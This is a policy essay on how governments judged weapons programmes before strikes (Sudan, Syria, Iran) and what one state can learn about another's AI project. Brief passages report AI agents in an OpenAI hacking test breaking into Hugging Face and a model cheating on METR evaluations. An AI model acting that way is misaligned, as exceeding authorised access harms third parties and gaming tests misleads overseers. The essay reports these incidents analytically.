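The chemistry was less conclusive than the CIA had thought. The body that oversees the treaty banning chemical weapons contradicted the American claim that EMPTA had no legitimate commercial use, according to a New York Times report relayed by the socialist news site WSWS (1998). Idris hired an American chemist who found no trace of EMPTA in samples from the site, but this wasn't decisive either, because he took them months later from a bombed factory.

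The laboratory may well have tested the soil correctly, but there was more doubt about how the soil had reached it. Suppose, as before, that 2% of similar-looking factories are making the chemical and that a sample from one of them tests positive 90% of the time. If the only possible mistake is a one-in-a-thousand laboratory error, a factory whose sample tests positive is about 95% likely to be making the chemical. If there is also a one-in-twenty chance that soil from a harmless factory is contaminated, mislabelled or faked before it arrives, that likelihood falls to about 26%. A second agent could have reduced this doubt by independently taking another sample, which would have been much more useful than retesting the first.

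Some of the suspicion may have been justified. The New York Review of Books describes later testimony by Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, about a compound called Hilat Koko a few miles away, so the missiles may have hit the wrong target. Even when a government is right that a city contains a dangerous project, it can bomb a harmless building by mistake.

The United States never had to prove its case to an outside body. Sudan asked the UN Security Council to send investigators, but the United States opposed the request. The Treasury had frozen about $24 million belonging to Idris. When he sued in 1999 to recover it, the government released the money instead of defending the freeze in court. *U.S. Bombing of Sudan* (1999), a release from the advocacy group Institute for Public Accuracy, also mentions a suit by Idris against the government. In 2010 an American appeals court rejected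 the factory's claims, holding that judges could not review the president's decision to attack it.

President Clinton and his advisers later told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that their judgement had been right, and pointed to the soil sample. The commission noted that after six years no independent evidence had emerged to support that judgement.

### Al Kibar, Syria, 2007

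The evidence on Syria was much better. American intelligence officials explained it to reporters in April 2008, seven months after Israeli aircraft destroyed the site. The transcript is titled *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008).

They had built up the case over several years:

- By 2001 they had learned that Syria was working with people from North Korea's nuclear programme, probably since about 1997.
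- By 2003 they thought the work was probably nuclear, but they didn't know where it was happening.
- In 2005 they had indications of a joint project in the Dayr az Zawr region of eastern Syria. Satellite searches found a large building near the Euphrates, at a place they called al Kibar. The building was already complete on the outside and gave no visible sign of what it was for.
- In spring 2007 they obtained dozens of photographs taken by hand, inside and outside the building, while it was under construction.

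The photographs showed the steel lining of a reactor vessel and a pattern of tubes for control rods and fuel, closely resembling North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Analysts matched the windows, doors and ducts in the photographs to the building in the satellite pictures. This check connected the evidence to the target without relying on the word of whoever had supplied it, and the sample from al-Shifa had no similar check.

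The officials then separated what they believed from how much evidence they had:

| Judgement | Confidence at the time of the strike |
|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters | High |
| North Koreans were helping to build this reactor | Medium, and higher after the strike |
| The reactor's plutonium was for a weapons programme | Low |

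The word "low" confused the reporters, because the officials also said they believed the reactor was for weapons. They meant that the evidence for this was thin. They had found no plant nearby for extracting plutonium from used fuel, which a bomb programme would need, and no sign of work on a warhead. One reporter said the project made no sense without the extraction plant, and an official agreed. *Cloak and stagger*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, later described the briefing as "linguistic fumbling". The officials' distinction was sound, but someone deciding whether to bomb a building could easily have taken "low confidence" to mean "probably not".

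The officials concluded that the reactor was for weapons by ruling out other uses. The building had no power lines, so it wasn't for electricity. It was poorly suited to research, and Syria already had better facilities for that. The water pipes didn't fit an oil-fired power station or an irrigation scheme. The officials also considered and rejected the possibility that North Korea had built the reactor in Syria for its own use. This kind of argument is only as reliable as its list of alternatives. The CIA had also argued by elimination about the soil in Khartoum, but its list was much worse, since it didn't know that the factory made medicines.

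The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush recalls in his memoirs that he refused, telling Olmert he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his own intelligence agencies said it had a weapons programme. Bush instead proposed diplomacy backed by the threat of force. Olmert found this unacceptable, and Israel attacked on 6 September 2007. The American officials said Israel had neither asked for nor received a "green light".

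Israel and the United States had shared intelligence and largely agreed about the facts, but their stakes were different. Suppose both put the chance that Syria wanted a bomb at 80%, and the chance that an attack would stop it at 90%. If a Syrian bomb would do Israel 100 units of harm and an attack would do it 20, attacking would be worthwhile for Israel once the chance that Syria wanted a bomb passed 22%. For the United States, with 30 units of harm from a bomb and 25 from an attack, the threshold would be 93%, which is above the shared estimate. Four years after invading Iraq over weapons that didn't exist, the United States had good reason to expect serious harm to itself from another attack on disputed evidence.

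Time also mattered. Syria had finished the cooling system in early August, and the Americans thought the reactor could start operating at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely. Once it was running, bombing it could have spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. Both governments clearly faced the same last chance to bomb it without that risk, but Bush still preferred to wait.

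Syria demolished what was left of the building on 10 October, buried the remains and built another on top. President Bashar al-Assad said Israel had hit "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. The White House (2008) said the cover-up had strengthened its belief that the reactor was not for peaceful purposes. Hiding the ruins is good evidence that the reactor was secret, but weaker evidence that it was for a bomb. Syria had broken its obligations by not declaring the reactor, so it had reason to hide even a peaceful one.

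Outside experts took longer to accept the American account. Arms Control Wonk's *Hayden on Al Kibar* (2008) still called the building a "probable" reactor a year after the attack. IAEA inspectors visited in June 2008 and found particles of processed uranium. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Nobody has publicly shown that Syria had a programme to design a bomb.

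People who defend Israel's 2007 decision to destroy the reactor often point out that Islamic State, which captured much of the surrounding region in 2014, might otherwise have seized it. That is a fair reason to be glad the reactor was gone, but no one could have offered it as evidence in 2007.

### The red line on Iran, 2012

Iran's programme was different because outsiders could see much of it. Inspectors regularly weighed its enriched uranium, and the dispute among governments was over why Iran wanted it. A nuclear weapons programme needs material for the explosive, a warhead design, and a missile or other means of delivery. American intelligence agencies estimated in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. At the briefing on Syria, one of the officials complained that reporters had misunderstood this. He said Iran had halted only its secret work on warheads and had continued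 to enrich uranium and develop missiles.

In early 2012, American intelligence chiefs told Congress that Iran was keeping open the option of building nuclear weapons, but that they did not know whether it would eventually decide to build them. In RAND's view, spying can't remove this kind of uncertainty.

At the UN in September 2012, Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, proposed a limit on Iran's nuclear programme, which he illustrated by drawing a red line across a cartoon of a bomb. He said Iran must not finish the middle stage of enrichment, meaning it must not collect enough uranium enriched to about 20% to make one bomb after further processing. Analysts put this at roughly 240 kg. Most of the work of enriching uranium to the 90% used in weapons is done by the time it reaches 20%, so a country with that much would need little time to finish.

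He said he drew the line at enrichment because enrichment plants were large enough to see and attack, whereas Iran might assemble a warhead in a small workshop that nobody would find. It was sensible to choose a line that outsiders could check, but that line measured what Iran could do, not what it intended.

Iran stayed below the limit. By November 2013, according to the IAEA's figures, it had produced about 410 kg of 20% uranium, but it had converted so much of this into a form used for reactor fuel that only about 196 kg still counted towards the limit. It also installed thousands more centrifuges, including a faster model, which shortened the time it would need to build a bomb if it decided to. A rival that knows exactly what will trigger an attack can avoid crossing that line while becoming more capable in ways the line doesn't cover.

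Netanyahu's supporters can reasonably say that the line worked, since Iran held back and then accepted limits in an interim deal in November 2013 and a fuller agreement in 2015. It may also have helped that the line didn't require proof of what Iran's leaders wanted. A Mossad cable from October 2012, which Al Jazeera later published, said Iran was not then carrying out the activity necessary to produce weapons, so Israel's own intelligence service could not have supplied proof that Iran was building a bomb.

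Netanyahu's red line didn't bind Israel either. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018, and Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in 2021. By mid-2022 Iran had enough 60% uranium for one bomb if enriched further, well past Netanyahu's line. Israel did not bomb Iran's enrichment plants for another three years.

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not authorised one. In May the IAEA reported that Iran had 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. It later put the total on the eve of the war at 440.9 kg. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, said Iran could make as many as ten bombs from this if it decided to build them, but that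 this did not mean it had one.

On 12 June 2025 the agency's 35-country Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its obligations because it had not cooperated fully since 2019 with an investigation into nuclear material at undeclared sites. The Board did not find that Iran was making a bomb. Israel began bombing the next day, and Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps towards turning its uranium into weapons. Nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Asked about Gabbard's testimony, President Trump said he didn't care what she had said.

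The stockpile was the strongest part of the case because inspectors had measured it and no other country without nuclear weapons was making 60% uranium. It also limited how much warning anyone would get if Iran decided to build a bomb. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* (2026) relays a Reuters report that American intelligence thought Iran could build one within three to six months. A government could believe Gabbard's assessment and still worry that Khamenei might change his mind.

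But Iran might have built up its stockpile because it wanted a bomb, a bargaining chip, or the ability to build a bomb quickly if someone attacked it. Any of these aims could explain the 440.9 kg. Using the quantity as a substitute for intention made the evidence precise, but it didn't show what Iran intended, which was the question that divided Washington's politicians from its analysts.

After the strikes, American estimates of the time Iran would need rose to between nine and twelve months, a delay of about half a year. Outsiders also lost much of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear programme. Before the war, the IAEA had inspected Iranian sites almost daily. Iran had told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that inspectors have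 never seen the plant and still don't know exactly where it is.

The evidence for the next attack was therefore worse. TRT World's *Trump weighs Iran strike despite intel saying no imminent nuclear threat* relays a New York Times report that American and Israeli intelligence had found little evidence that Iran had resumed high-level enrichment or was working on a warhead. Much of the uranium was apparently buried under the bombed sites. The United States and Israel still began a larger war on 28 February 2026, and the first strikes killed Khamenei.

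Trump told congressional leaders on 4 March that Iran would otherwise have had a nuclear weapon within two weeks, according to Time (2026). Two weeks later, Gabbard said in written testimony that Iran had made "no efforts" to rebuild its enrichment plants since the previous June. She left that out when she spoke, and according to Al-Monitor (2026) she told senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild. Her two statements might be compatible if "recover" meant something short of reconstruction, but neither supports Trump's two-week estimate.

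California Insider's *Iran Regime ‘Intact but Largely Degraded,’ Intelligence Director Gabbard Says* reports that a senator asked Gabbard whether the intelligence agencies had judged Iran to be an "imminent nuclear threat". She replied that it was up to the president to decide what was imminent. Deciding whether to attack is the president's job, but how soon Iran could have a bomb is a matter of fact. If the president settles that as well, the agencies' evidence is no check on his decision to attack.

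By May, the new war had not changed the American estimate of nine to twelve months. Israel National News' *US report*, also relaying Reuters, gives two likely reasons: Iran still had its enriched uranium, and the United States had mostly hit conventional military targets.

A ceasefire in April reduced the fighting, and the two sides signed a memorandum in June. The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. On 9 September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three countries voted for the referral and three, including China and Russia, voted against it, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*. Since China and Russia have vetoes in the Council, sanctions are unlikely.

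In a report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. It also could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. The Iranian news site Tabnak, which published a Persian text of the report, stressed that this does not prove Iran diverted any. That is correct, but Iran is not letting inspectors check. Grossi said in October that he had seen no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

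Iran says it cannot admit inspectors to the damaged sites during a war, and it accuses its enemies of using the agency's findings as cover for attacks. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that military action has followed such findings twice in eighteen months. Iran may be using this as an excuse, but any country in its position would notice the pattern. If attacks follow inspectors' reports, even a government with nothing to hide has a reason to keep inspectors out, so its refusal is weaker evidence of guilt.

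At the start of December 2026 the war was still unresolved. *Iran vows to break stalemate* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that the United States was blockading Iranian ports and that Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. In late November Israel's defence minister had made a new accusation, that Iran was developing chemical weapons, which Iran denied. *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that the minister gave no details of where the work was happening or how far it had got.

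### What governments had proved and what they assumed

| Case | Proved at the time | Assumed | Known since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | Iraq still had the uranium it had declared | It had no large secret enrichment programme | It had one, and was trying to make a bomb |
| Al-Shifa, 1998 | A soil sample contained EMPTA | The factory was the source, and nerve gas was the only explanation | The factory made medicines, and no independent evidence of nerve gas has appeared |
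| Al Kibar, 2007 | Syria had nearly finished a secret reactor | Its plutonium was for bombs | The IAEA agrees that it was very likely a reactor, but the weapons programme remains unproven |
| Iran, June 2025 | Iran had over 400 kg of 60% uranium | It was moving towards a bomb | The uranium is unaccounted for, and no public proof of a decision to build a bomb has emerged |
| Iran, February 2026 | Inspectors could not account for the uranium | A bomb was weeks away | American intelligence had seen no rebuilding of enrichment plants |

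The claims that held up were mostly about things that someone had photographed or weighed. Governments had much weaker evidence of what those things were for, and in all four attacks from 1998 onwards they used force without public proof of that purpose. The purpose was easier to infer at Al Kibar, because a hidden reactor with no power lines has few innocent uses, than it would be for a large data centre, which has many.

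## What can one state learn about another's AI project?

The case against Syria's reactor was strong because analysts had photographs from inside the building and could think of few innocent uses for it. A government worried about a foreign data centre will usually have neither advantage. If the other country refuses inspections, the government must rely on satellites, public records, intercepted communications, spies and whatever AI models that country has released. These sources reveal far more about buildings than about the systems running inside them or their owners' plans.

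### Finding the data centres

AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a large cluster needs a big power supply and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) tried to work out how small a cluster can get before these signs disappear. They were studying how to enforce AI treaties, but satellite photography doesn't require the permission of the country being photographed, so the findings also apply where there is no treaty.

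A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. It could fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it would need cooling towers or large chillers, which would look out of place on a building that small. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

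| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Data centres at least this large, worldwide | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 | With difficulty |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | No |

The counts come from a 2023 estimate by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought they had probably missed some sites, including Chinese ones.

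The evidence that satellites can find 10 MW sites comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every site in his sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that. The largest of those four had a capacity of 3.2 MW, so the test shows little about sites between 3.2 and 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten note that they rely on this one study. The study shows that detection is possible at 10 MW, but it doesn't rule out detecting smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods.

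A program that finds every data centre may still raise many false alarms. In a country with 100,000 large buildings, of which 100 are data centres above 10 MW, a program that found all 100 but wrongly flagged 1% of the other buildings would produce about 1,100 alerts, about 1,000 of them false. Analysts would have to check each alert with more detailed images or other sources. Electricity records would help, but a rival's power companies are unlikely to share them, and a steady 10 MW load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a large hospital campus.

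Another approach is to count chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, searched permits, company documents and satellite pictures. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The share is low partly because Epoch looked only for large sites that it could verify from public sources. It traced far more chips, 15.7 million or about 78%, to the particular companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

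Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That would set a rough but very high upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Knowing which company owns a chip also doesn't reveal its location, which a government would need to know to stop a national programme by bombing.

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They say they have not investigated concealment enough and that their conclusions about it are very uncertain. Even much smaller sites could matter, because 1,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed would pass the limit in the MIRI draft treaty in about twelve days, and 10,000 would pass it in about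 28 hours.

A government learns more from an unsuccessful search when the suspected site is large, because large sites are easier to find. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret cluster. If the cluster would be large enough for a search to have a 90% chance of finding it, then finding nothing should lower their estimate to about 2%. If it would be small enough that the search had only a 10% chance, their estimate should fall only to about 18%. American analysts in 2002 treated failed searches in Iraq as a sign of good concealment. A government looking for small AI clusters could make the same mistake more easily, because failing to find one would in fact be weak evidence that none existed.

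### What satellites show at a known site

Satellites are better at following construction at a known site than at finding an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two very large data centres with public information about them.

The first site, at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, is being built by Khazna, which announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The steelwork was only nearing completion in August, so the announcement was premature unless Khazna meant something unusual by "steel structures". Khazna had also said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase. A foreign government that believed the early announcements would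 have thought the project was much further ahead than it was. Companies exaggerate to impress investors and customers, and Saddam Hussein similarly left his neighbours unsure whether he still had weapons that he no longer had.

The second site is the AI company xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch counted its cooling units and estimated that the site used between 200 and 500 MW. The published figure of 300 MW falls within that range, but someone who had only the estimate would be unsure of the site's power use by a factor of two and a half. The pictures can't show what type of chips are inside or how many.

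Pictures of a data centre taken during construction can show more, because the foundations may indicate how many rows of equipment the building will hold. Once the roof is on and the site is running, there may be little to see except vehicles. The most useful photographs of al Kibar were also taken during construction.

### Judging what the systems can do

A government that has found a data centre still doesn't know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Training produces distinctive traffic between chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that this traffic stays on the site's internal network, where outsiders can't see it.

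Counting chips can lead a government to overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) imagines American officials noticing that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concluding that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. For underestimation, the essay cites a real case, DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that needed relatively little compute. DeepSeek partly credited better algorithms, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said the model's release in January 2025 had surprised them. DeepSeek was not a secret project, so finding its data centres would not have been enough to prevent the surprise.

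A spy inside the laboratory could report which model it was training and how well that model did in tests. This would be much better evidence than satellite pictures, but it might not settle how dangerous the model was. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers themselves haven't been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. A finished model can also gain abilities through further training, or through software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

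Even people with authorised access have trouble measuring capability. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. If a foreign agency stole these results, its analysts would have to choose between the two figures, and those who already feared the project could choose the higher one.

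Even developers don't always know what their systems have done. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents were responsible, although it ran the test and had access to the records. By then, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A foreign government would normally know much less than the developer, though it might learn of an incident like this from the victim.

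Even a reliable test score may not show how dangerous a foreign AI system is. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) thought that definitions of advanced AI based on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or affect the outcome of military conflicts. These questions are better, but a government would find them harder to answer about another country's system.

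### What released Chinese models reveal

Outsiders can get some evidence of Chinese capability without spying. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler, 2026), names seven Chinese developers with capable systems: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. Many of their models have open weights, so a foreign laboratory can download one, run it on its own computers and test it for as long as it likes.

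Remler finds that the Chinese systems can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, scored just behind the leading American models of the time on popular coding benchmarks. He also reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are twelve times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is a serious security weakness and a reason not to connect such an agent to anything important, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek is close to superintelligence.

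He argues that governments should judge these systems by what they can do in absolute terms, not by how far they trail American ones. A model that can run a cyberattack is dangerous even if a better one exists. This standard is sensible for defence, but a government that fears domination also needs the comparison, for the reason Delaney gave. A Chinese model that was dangerous in absolute terms but weaker than America's would give China no way to dominate.

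Tests of a released model set a lower limit on what the laboratory could do when it finished that model. They can't show what the laboratory has kept to itself, and it may have made something much better since. If a company that usually publishes its models stopped, its rivals might suspect a breakthrough, but it might have stopped for commercial reasons or because it feared that a strong test result would make it a target. If governments start bombing laboratories on the evidence of published models, laboratories will have a strong reason to stop publishing them.

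The United States has made little public use of this evidence. By June 2026, Remler says, the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models came out. He wants assessments within 72 hours of each release. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, an older study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued that the United States and its allies couldn't gather detailed enough information on Chinese AI research to make rational decisions. The study relied on open scientific literature and warned that agreements based on trust would be worthless without access to that literature.

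### What China wants from AI

CNAS examined China's approach to AGI from four perspectives and described it as a messy mix. It added that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. Other specialists have studied similar evidence and reached firmer but opposite conclusions.

In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. He thinks they want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology. His newsletter, High Capacity, discusses a Beijing city policy whose title contains a Chinese term that can mean either "AGI" or "general-purpose AI". The policy offers much the same support for computing, data and models as any other AI policy, and it does not describe a radical change in society. An analyst who always translated the term as "AGI" would find far more evidence of a race than one who translated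 it as "general-purpose AI".

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that China's AGI ambition is real. It traces policy from a 2018 Politburo session, through local AGI initiatives that began in 2020, to an August 2025 national plan that it says contains AGI-linked targets. It also argues that Beijing pursues frontier breakthroughs and practical uses together because each supports the other. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* likewise describes AGI as a shared goal of Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government.

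High Capacity reports that many Chinese company leaders, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, talk openly and often about pursuing AGI. It is harder to tell how far the state shares their goal. In ChinaTalk's dialogue *An anon asks the question*, one speaker sees Liang's meetings with Xi Jinping and Premier Li Qiang as serious state recognition. The other replies that Chinese leaders meet many technology companies, and that makers of hardware and cars got the most prestigious seats.

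This evidence is weak because an analyst would expect to see most of it whether Beijing was determined to build AGI first or only wanted economic growth. Suppose the analyst starts out 30% sure that Beijing is determined to build AGI first. Perhaps 95% of governments with that aim would subsidise chips, data and models, but so would 85% of governments that only wanted growth. Learning about the subsidies should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 32%. To learn much more, the analyst would need evidence expected under only one of these aims, such as an order to put AGI ahead of profitable uses of AI.

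Chinese observers face the same problem when they study the United States. An article in China-US Focus treats American AI policy as a strategy for technological leadership in AGI. Its evidence includes support for the Stargate data centres and an executive order on AI leadership from Trump's first term. American officials could reasonably reply that the order was about AI in general, but Chinese officials say much the same about their own plans.

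Research that looks ordinary can have a second purpose. Chang, Weber and Chou (2025) find in *China's Embodied AI* that China is developing AI for robots and drones for commercial reasons and as a path to AGI. If that path worked, a foreign government watching for giant training runs might be watching the wrong technology, as Western agencies were when Iraq enriched uranium with electromagnets.

A company's stated purpose also doesn't limit what the state might do with its system. Remler points to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work, and concludes that any Chinese company can function as an instrument of the state. The law makes it more plausible that Beijing would take over a private laboratory's breakthrough. It doesn't show that Beijing plans to use one to attack anyone, just as Iran's stock of uranium didn't show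 that Iran had decided to build a bomb.

Evidence about China's aims is of little use for judging the risk of loss of control, which CNAS lists among the five ways AGI could change the balance of power. OpenAI didn't plan the attack on Hugging Face, so a spy who had read the company's strategy beforehand would have found no sign of it. A government that fears this kind of accident would learn more from how closely a laboratory watches its agents, whether it can shut them down quickly, and what it did after earlier incidents. Former employees could know these things, and some would be willing to talk.

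### Can rivals recognise a bid for dominance in time?

MAIM only works if states notice a rival's bid for dominance early enough. An AI Frontiers article casts doubt on whether they can, partly because chip counts are unreliable.

AI Frontiers also raises the concern that a laboratory might achieve a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before its rivals understood what had happened. Given that risk, an alarming report could set off the Hobbesian trap, in which each side attacks for fear of being attacked, even if neither was close to superintelligence.

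Each side would also have many places to watch. AI Frontiers counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing leading models, plus others in allied countries. It argues that China has the easier task, because security at American laboratories is lax, while Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate and operate in a state that can monitor its people closely. Americans can study China's open models, which reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. If this is right, the United States would judge Chinese projects on worse evidence than China has about American ones.

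Better spying could make an AI rivalry more dangerous. An agent who steals technical files to find out how advanced a project is may also bring home the methods for copying it, and the victim can't tell which the agent was after. The victim may respond with more secrecy, or with false information that understates its progress. Once its rivals discover the deception, they will have reason to distrust genuine signs that a project is harmless.

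MIRI also criticises MAIM, using conditions from the general theory of deterrence. Three of these concern the red line:

- A state can't do the thing its rivals fear without crossing the line.
- The rivals can see whether it has crossed.
- They can explain clearly in advance where the line is.

MIRI thinks MAIM has trouble with all three. AI abilities improve together, so a company that only wants a better programming assistant will probably also produce a better AI researcher. MIRI also shares Delaney's worry that a rival could advance in steps too small to justify an attack.

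*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, gives a partial answer. It says states need ways to tell destabilising projects from acceptable ones, so that they don't sabotage data centres that merely serve consumers. It lists some critical capabilities, including highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. It also says the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on espionage alone. It expresses hope that AI systems will help with verification if AI development comes to need less computing power or becomes less centralised.

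MIRI objects that the argument about inspections is circular. A state that threatens to attack if its rival crosses a line must be able to tell when that happens, but it may need the inspections to do so. Spies and satellites provide some evidence from the start, so the argument isn't entirely circular. But the first threats would rest on the weakest evidence, and a state that had done nothing wrong could face threats until it let inspectors in. MIRI suggests that states might have to threaten a rival's other assets to get inspections, which it says seems unprecedented.

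In a post on X that MIRI quotes, Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote MAIM, later proposed a clearer threshold of thousands of AI systems doing "fully automated AI research". The commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay would wait for the same signal. Hendrycks called this the most credible path to superintelligence, because the systems would keep building better versions of themselves. Like the commenter, he thinks the process would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

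Drawing the line at automated AI research has advantages over using a list of capabilities. A laboratory's employees would know whether it had automated its research, while nobody may know how dangerous its next model will be. A spy could report that thousands of AI systems had replaced people in choosing and running the experiments. The line is also close to the danger itself, since a laboratory that automates its research might improve its systems much faster than its rivals could. The experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists also saw the automation of research as a better sign of strategic risk than benchmark scores.

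The word "fully" is hard to apply because laboratories will probably hand over research to AI in stages. A company could keep a few people approving decisions that the systems had in effect already made, and its rivals would then argue about whether it had fully handed over its research.

MIRI also objects that the line comes very late. Once a rival has systems that can do all the research, it may need only a short time to turn them into a weapon. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the process takes months, as Hendrycks expects. Suppose a foreign intelligence service needed eight weeks to notice and confirm the change. If the process took six months, its government would have about four months left for diplomacy or sabotage. If it took three weeks, it would be over before the service had confirmed anything. No laboratory has publicly completed this process, so neither side can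 cite a case that settles how long it would take.

Drawing the line late, when thousands of AI systems are doing all of a project's research, would make a government less likely to attack an ordinary company, because few harmless projects would reach that point. It would also make the government more likely to miss a dangerous project that moved quickly or was well hidden. To limit the harm from mistakes, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states begin with small, covert sabotage and escalate only if that fails. A government needs less proof to disrupt a training run than to bomb a building, provided the victim doesn't treat the sabotage as an act of war.

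MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in data centres. Foreign governments can see these activities much more easily than automated research. But a country could cross such a line while building something harmless, and MIRI accepts that enforcing it would delay some benefits of advanced AI.

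## Could a compute threshold serve as a trigger that others can verify?

MIRI would draw the line at chips and data centres because other countries can see them. A compute threshold turns that idea into a numerical limit. Governments would agree that nobody may train an AI system with more than a set amount of computation, and a state that found a larger training run could treat it as grounds for action without having to prove what the system could do or what its owner wanted. This works only if outsiders can tell when a run has passed the limit and if passing it is reasonable evidence of danger.

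### Why treaty drafters count compute

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their abilities, but they settled on compute because nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. Compute is easier to know in advance because a developer has to reserve chips and electricity for the whole run. An inspector with access to the developer's plans can calculate the total compute before training ends by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run.

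The chips are also hard to obtain. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, that TSMC makes almost all of the advanced chips, and that only three companies make the special memory AI chips need. Inspectors could follow new chips from those few factories to the data centres that buy them, which they couldn't do with an algorithm because anyone can copy one in seconds.

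Arms-control treaties have often used numbers to avoid arguments about wording. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons and the 1922 naval treaty that limited the size of warships. But the size of a training run indicates a model's danger less directly than yield indicates a bomb's destructive power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls it only "sometimes a proxy for risk".

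### Limits a thousand times apart

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four, all from 2025, specify a compute threshold: the draft by Scher and colleagues, and the proposals by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and the physicist Anthony Aguirre. The table also includes the European Union's AI Act for contrast.

| Proposal or law | Bans training above | Regulates or monitors training above |
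|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| EU AI Act | No ban | 10^25 FLOP |

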